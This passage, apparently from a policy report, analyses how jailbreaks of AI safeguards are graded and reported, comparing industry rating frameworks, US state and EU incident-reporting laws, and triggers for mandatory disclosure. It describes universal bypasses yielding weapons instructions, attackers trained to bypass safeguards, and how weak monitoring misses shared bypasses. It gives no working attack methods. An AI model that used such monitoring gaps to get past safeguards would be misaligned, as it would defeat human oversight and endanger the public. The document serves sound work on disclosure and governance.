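Because a bypass is graded by comparison with existing tools, its level can change without any new discovery about it. The level falls when other tools can provide the same help, as in the Log4Shell example, and rises if someone publishes the method. This is sensible for setting priorities, since developers should spend less time on help that attackers can get elsewhere and more on methods that have become public.

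It is harder to defend as the basis for a legal duty. A developer might have to report a bypass in June but not in December, even though it had done nothing in between. If the developer also chose the assessment date, it could benefit from waiting until a competitor released a model with similar abilities.

The comparison also makes the rating depend on other companies' safeguards. FAR.AI could find a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If such a weakly protected model counts as an available tool, a bypass of a better-protected model gives attackers nothing new unless that model is more capable. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and each has an equally bad bypass. Each bypass scores zero because attackers could use the other model instead, yet attackers would lose the capability only if both were fixed. An assessor who rates one bypass at a time will miss this unless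 they exclude what attackers can get only by bypassing another model.

### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other companies to help develop it, including for other kinds of catastrophic harm. Their main objection is to how developers would use it, because developers still grade the bypasses that outsiders report to them. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs, and do not guarantee that they will act.

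Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude bypasses from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, but users can't describe a method through them and get no confirmation that anyone has read the complaint. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

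Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part. A company that records a report of a dangerous bypass creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which could help victims prove negligence. Any reporting duty would therefore also give a company a reason to avoid learning about bypasses. Their evidence for this legal motive is indirect, and an understaffed safety team could also explain an unanswered email.

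The secrecy rules in Anthropic's paid programme for weapons-related bypasses apply even after the company has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may warn the others. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is unpaid but much more open. Anyone can take part without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to the pressure Anthropic came under in June, not to any difference in risk.

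They propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- Secrecy agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. They should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert, and a company that overrules the expert should need approval from its leadership and include the case in published statistics.
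- Reporting programmes should stay open all year and cover more than one kind of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on bypasses and repairs with each other.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many bypasses each model had, how severe they were, and how long fixes took.

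Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the center. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers' cooperation.

The appeals process would address self-grading most directly. The rule against lowering a CJS level does little if nobody outside the company can question the four scores behind it, and on appeal an independent expert could. The clearinghouse would go further because the company would no longer make the first assessment. Researchers who distrust the government may prefer the clearinghouse to CNAS's process, in which government agencies decide when to disclose a bypass. But intelligence agencies probably know more about what attackers can already do, which is the hardest part to grade.

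### The industry's version in November 2026

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but the article found no confirmation that it had contributed to the framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind among the other members, so the framework has wider backing than a scale led by one company.

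The Forum also scores each bypass from 0 to 3 on four axes. Capability gain and scope determine its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain matters more than in Anthropic's draft. It limits how high or low the rest of the rating can go, so a bypass that offers attackers little should not get a high rating just because it is easy to find. A score of 3 means the bypassed model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards.

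The Forum kept the comparison with existing tools, which shifts as those tools change. For example, a bypass that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if it works no better than services sold on the black market. The Forum stresses that the developer should still handle such a bypass through its ordinary procedures.

The Forum's members are still the companies whose models the framework would rate, so it has not answered the objection to self-grading. Resilient Cyber had recommended giving the work to a body with broader membership, such as the software security organisation OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author helped found that project and so has a stake in the recommendation. But the objection is reasonable, since outsiders would also hesitate to trust a scale for software flaws that only software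 vendors controlled.

No government appears to have adopted either scale. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its framework in the meantime. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government about "significant" bypasses is not tied to a CJS level, so the company still decides which ones to report.

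## What a reporting criterion for bypasses would have to measure

Three US states and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents, but none of these laws clearly requires them to report a bypass that has caused no harm.

### What the laws require today

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require harm:

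- someone gains access to, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury.

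The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer, which does not cover a person getting past a safeguard. The definition is so narrow that a developer would not have to report the theft of its entire model until somebody was hurt.

SB 53 also sets a 24-hour reporting deadline when a critical safety incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A dangerous bypass triggers this deadline only if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 appears not to have met it.

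The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closer to covering bypasses. It required large developers to disclose a "safety incident" within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. An incident could be "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" or the unauthorised use of a model, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal bypass that produced usable instructions for a chemical weapon would probably have qualified, but a bypass for one harmless question would not. The wording resembles the nuclear rule on seriously degraded barriers. The Act didn't define "critical failure", just as the nuclear rule doesn't define "seriously".

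The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment she had negotiated on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), list the same four kinds of incident as California's law. Developers now have fewer definitions to follow, but the change removed the only clause in these state laws that could have covered a harmless bypass.

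Illinois copied the same definition into SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin a year later. The act sets that later date for safety frameworks and audits but gives no separate date for incident reports, so incident reporting seems more likely to begin when the act takes effect.

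In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code is voluntary. Developers that follow it accept a duty to report "without undue delay". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that "causes or is reasonably suspected to have caused" a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The disruption must have happened, though the model's role in it need only be suspected.

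| Law | Deadline for an incident report | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably 1 January 2027 |
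| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |

The EU code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting them among the questions the code leaves open. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it, and the code expects them to update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting those risks. A serious bypass could undermine those reasons, so the AI Office might learn of it through an updated report, which would be slow for an urgent problem.

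California and Illinois also forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer claims that experts would need 200 hours to bypass its safeguards, and a tester then does it in 10. The earlier claim may have been reasonable, but repeating it after the test probably would not be. Neither law, however, requires the developer to correct the claim or tell the state what the tester found.

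### The Cyber Resilience Act and evidence of exploitation

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on hardware and software products, uses a different trigger. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their product that is "actively exploited", which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against somebody's system. This duty is set to begin on 11 September 2026.

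The manufacturer has 24 hours after becoming aware of the exploitation to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer may, but need not, report a vulnerability that an honest researcher finds and nobody exploits.

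This trigger has two advantages for ordinary software. Programs contain far more vulnerabilities than attackers ever use, so the authorities hear mainly about the ones doing damage. The authorities also avoid keeping a central list of unrepaired weaknesses, which attackers would want to steal.

The act probably does not cover a chatbot available only through a website, because it regulates products rather than standalone online services. But a legislator could copy its trigger into an AI law, so it matters how well the trigger would work there.

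A company whose server has been hacked may find strange files, unknown accounts or missing data, and investigators can often trace these to a particular vulnerability. Using a bypass leaves much less evidence, because the attacker only has to ask a question and read the answer. If an attack follows two months later, there may be no sign that an AI system helped plan it. The developer has the conversation in its logs, perhaps for only 30 days, but the attacker got past the classifier that would have flagged it.

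Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to bypass AI safeguards so they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. A developer would notice at most a few accounts asking about these subjects.

Suppose a developer's monitoring notices 2 per cent of the accounts that misuse a bypass, each independently of the others. The chance that it notices at least one of n accounts is:

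1 − 0.98^n

If five skilled attackers share the bypass, the developer has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing at least one of them. If 100 people use it, the chance is 87 per cent. A duty to report that begins with evidence of exploitation would therefore produce reports mostly about popular bypasses, although a secret one shared by five capable people could be more dangerous. For models that anyone can download, the developer has no logs, so the chance of noticing is close to zero.

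### Five possible triggers

A law could require a report when a bypass exists, when it shows a protection claim to be false, when its severity passes a threshold, when the developer has not put a compensatory measure in place in time, or when there is evidence that attackers have used the bypass. To compare these five criteria, suppose a developer learns of 1,000 bypass methods in a year, counting all variants of a method as one. The figures below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

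The existence of a bypass is the easiest trigger to apply, because the developer only has to confirm that the model gave an answer its safeguards should have blocked and decide whether the method is new. This trigger would produce 1,000 reports, most of them trivial. Limiting the reporting duty to universal bypasses would help less than it seems, since the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited found tens to hundreds of these in each of two models.

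A developer could evade the duty to report by looking for fewer bypasses or by refusing to accept reports from outsiders. It could also send the regulator every bypass without comment, so that officials have to find the few serious cases among 1,000.

To determine whether a bypass makes a protection claim false, the developer must measure attack effort: how many hours the testers needed, how skilled they were, which tools they had and how many kinds of request they unlocked. It then compares the result with what it promised. Ortega gives an example of a claim specific enough to test this way, that a model cannot help a technical user who is not a cybersecurity expert to discover and exploit vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. If a bypass lets such a user do so with the model's help, the claim is false.

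Ortega's trigger is wider because it covers any event that weakens a claim. If the claim is that experts need 200 hours on average, a success after 150 hours is slight evidence against it, and the developer would have to decide whether that is enough to report. Requiring a report only when a finding contradicts the claim is easier to apply and might produce eight reports a year.

A developer could evade the criterion by claiming very little for its safeguard, so someone else would have to set a minimum. The developer could also argue that the tester was the wrong kind of attacker. If it claims only that the safeguard stops novices, and counts everyone who succeeds as an expert, no finding can refute the claim. It should therefore have to define "novice" in advance and regularly test the safeguard with people who fit the definition.

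To report bypasses above a **severity threshold**, the developer has to judge how much each one adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works, and how easily others could obtain and use it. If the threshold were "high", the imaginary developer might send 20 reports. Some would cover bypasses that don't contradict any of its claims, such as one that took experts 400 hours to find when the developer had promised only that its safeguards would hold for 200.

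A company that grades its own bypasses can avoid reporting them by scoring them low, or by waiting until a competitor's model offers the same help. The state laws partly address the second problem by disregarding information from a model only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If a severity scale used the same rule, a developer could not excuse a bypass by pointing to another company's chatbot.

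The rule would also have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, which rested on evidence that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. That might have been unfair, because if a freely downloadable model gives the same help to anyone who asks, a bypass of a better-protected model adds little danger, however the law classifies the source.

**Lack of a timely compensatory measure.** The developer measures how long it took to put a substitute protection in place and how well that protection works. On its own, this trigger would produce many reports. A sensible developer might leave 600 trivial bypasses open for months because fixing them would block too many harmless requests, and it would have to report all 600. If the duty covered only high-severity bypasses, the number might fall to five. The nuclear security rules have a similar limit, requiring a call about an uncompensated weakness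 only if it could let in people or weapons.

A developer could most easily evade this trigger by installing a filter that blocks little more than the exact prompt the tester used. Suppose the filter lets through 1 per cent of attempts with the original wording but 40 per cent of paraphrases and translations. The developer would have met its deadline even though the bypass still often worked when reworded or translated. It should therefore have to publish or submit both rates, and an outside tester should produce the variants.

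Developers could also delay the start of the reporting deadline by studying a bypass for weeks before they "confirm" it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) prevents this by starting the 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one did. The developer may amend its report later, so it can report before it fully understands the incident.

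If developers must report a bypass when they find evidence that attackers have used it, the number of reports depends on how hard they look. A developer might send three reports one year and 30 the next only because it had improved its monitoring, and it would then look worse than a careless competitor. A developer could avoid most reports by keeping logs for only a few days or never searching them.

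Regulators could test how well a developer's monitoring detects bypasses. Testers would use a known bypass from accounts that look ordinary, and the developer would count how many of those accounts its monitoring flagged. If it flagged only two out of 100, finding no bypasses in normal use would be very weak evidence that none had occurred. Regulators could also require a developer that learns of a serious bypass to search its old logs for it and report the result, even if it finds nothing.

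### Four findings compared

Suppose a developer has claimed that experts would need at least 200 hours to find a universal bypass of its weapons safeguards, and that a classifier screens every conversation. After discovering a weakness, the developer has 24 hours to put a substitute protection in place. The severity threshold is "high".

| Finding | A bypass exists | A protection claim is false | Severity is high | No timely protection | Evidence of use |
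|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow bypass yields public information, and the developer leaves it open | Report | No report | No report | Report | No report |
| A trusted tester finds a universal bypass in 30 hours, and the developer blocks it within a day | Report | Report | Depends on how much secrecy lowers the score | No report | No report |
| Someone posts the same bypass online, and it still works a week later | Report | Report | Report | Report | No report until someone detects misuse |
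| A faulty update switches off the classifier for three days, and staff restore it within an hour of noticing | No report | Report | No score, because nobody found a bypass | No report | Report only if the logs show misuse |

A regulator gains nothing from a separate report on the narrow bypass. The information was already public, and the developer had good reason not to spend time on the bypass.

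The trusted tester's bypass is more debatable. Arguably, an entry in the developer's own records is enough, because the developer acted quickly and nobody misused the method. But the safeguard took 30 hours to beat instead of 200, and the regulator may have relied on the higher figure. The same method might also work on other companies' models, which the developer cannot fix. A confidential report would be consistent with the nuclear four-hour criterion, which has no clear exception for operators that have already compensated for a failure.

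Anyone can use a bypass once it is posted online, but a rule that requires a report only after exploitation may still not produce one. A legislator who prefers such a rule could fix this by treating publication as evidence of use. That presumption would be reasonable for a universal bypass posted on a popular forum, and the developer would not have to identify an attacker before reporting.

The classifier is the simplest of the four because the ordinary nuclear criterion for failed equipment applies to it unchanged. The developer only has to establish how long the classifier was off and whether it would have failed when needed. If a program sent the classifier a few known harmful requests every hour, an outage would go unnoticed for about half an hour on average instead of three days.

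The nuclear criterion for shared causes also applies to AI safeguards. If the same update had switched off account monitoring too, the developer would have lost two safeguards to a single cause, and that would deserve a report even if each outage alone seemed minor.

The table does show a problem with starting a deadline when the developer notices the fault. The developer restored the classifier within an hour of noticing, so it met its 24-hour limit even though the classifier had been off for three days. For an outage, the time should count from the start of the fault, which engineers can usually find in the records. The deadline for a bypass has to start at discovery, because the bypass may have existed since the model's release and every developer would otherwise be late from the start.

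Only the protection claim separates the narrow bypass from the other three findings, so it seems the best basis for deciding whether to report. But it doesn't measure urgency, and it wouldn't distinguish the blocked bypass from the published one. The other measures are more useful for setting the deadline. For example, the developer could have 72 hours to report a bypass it has already blocked, and 24 hours if the bypass is severe and still open, or if someone has published or used it.

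Four invented cases cannot prove that such a rule would work, and the result depends heavily on the two claims the developer made. If the developer had claimed nothing about experts or classifiers, every entry in the column would be "no report". A severity threshold is therefore a useful backstop, because a very dangerous bypass should be reported to the regulator even if it contradicts none of the developer's claims.

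Legislators could use the existing reporting systems for this. The three state laws already name an office to receive reports, let developers amend their reports, and exempt the reports from public records laws. But their definitions of what must be reported don't include a bypass that causes no harm. California's technology department must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only those that determine which models and developers the law applies to. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law in annual reports that begin in 2028.

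### Reporting the rest in aggregate

Under such a combined rule, the imaginary developer might report about 20 of its 1,000 bypasses individually. The other 980 are still useful because if minor bypasses become twice as easy to find within six months, serious ones may later become easier to find too.

Developers could report bypasses in aggregate, giving the number of methods, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same figures from their clearinghouse. The state laws also provide for annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But these reports will cover only critical safety incidents, so they may not include bypasses.

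A count of bypasses is misleading without the amount of testing that produced it. Suppose one company finds 40 methods in 2,000 hours of testing and another finds 10 in 100 hours. The first reports four times as many bypasses, but its testers found 20 per 1,000 hours, compared with 100 at the second. A regulator who published only the totals would make the company that searched harder look worse. Testers' skill also affects the rate, so the figures are most useful for comparing one company's results over time.

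Average repair times can leave out the worst cases. If a developer fixes eight bypasses in two days each and leaves two open for 90 days, its average repair time is two days, because the average includes only completed repairs. A better measure would be the share of bypasses still open after one day, a week, a month and three months, reported separately for each level of severity. Developers should also be able to mark a bypass as deliberately left open, with a reason, because fixing every trivial one would make the product worse.

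Totals also don't show how bypasses are connected. Several narrow methods may together amount to a universal one, or a method that looks minor at one company may work on five companies' models. The developer therefore needs to record each method under a label that other companies also use. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement for members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about such weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the companies use the agreement.

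The records would also show how often unconnected testers find the same bypass, and developers could include that rate in their totals without revealing any method.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Adding a page of bypass statistics would take little extra work, and quarterly figures would reveal a sudden drop in the effort needed for a bypass sooner than an annual report would. The state could keep each company's figures confidential, because the law covers so few developers that readers could easily guess which one an anonymous entry described.

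Someone outside the company would still have to check the severity ratings, because a developer could keep a serious bypass out of the individual reports by rating it as minor. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its published safety framework, among other duties, so it would include bypass records if the framework required the developer to keep them.

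An auditor could regrade a random sample instead of all 980. If five in a sample of 50 had been rated too low, the best estimate for the whole list would be 98. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to more than 200, but even 30 would be reason enough to examine the rest.
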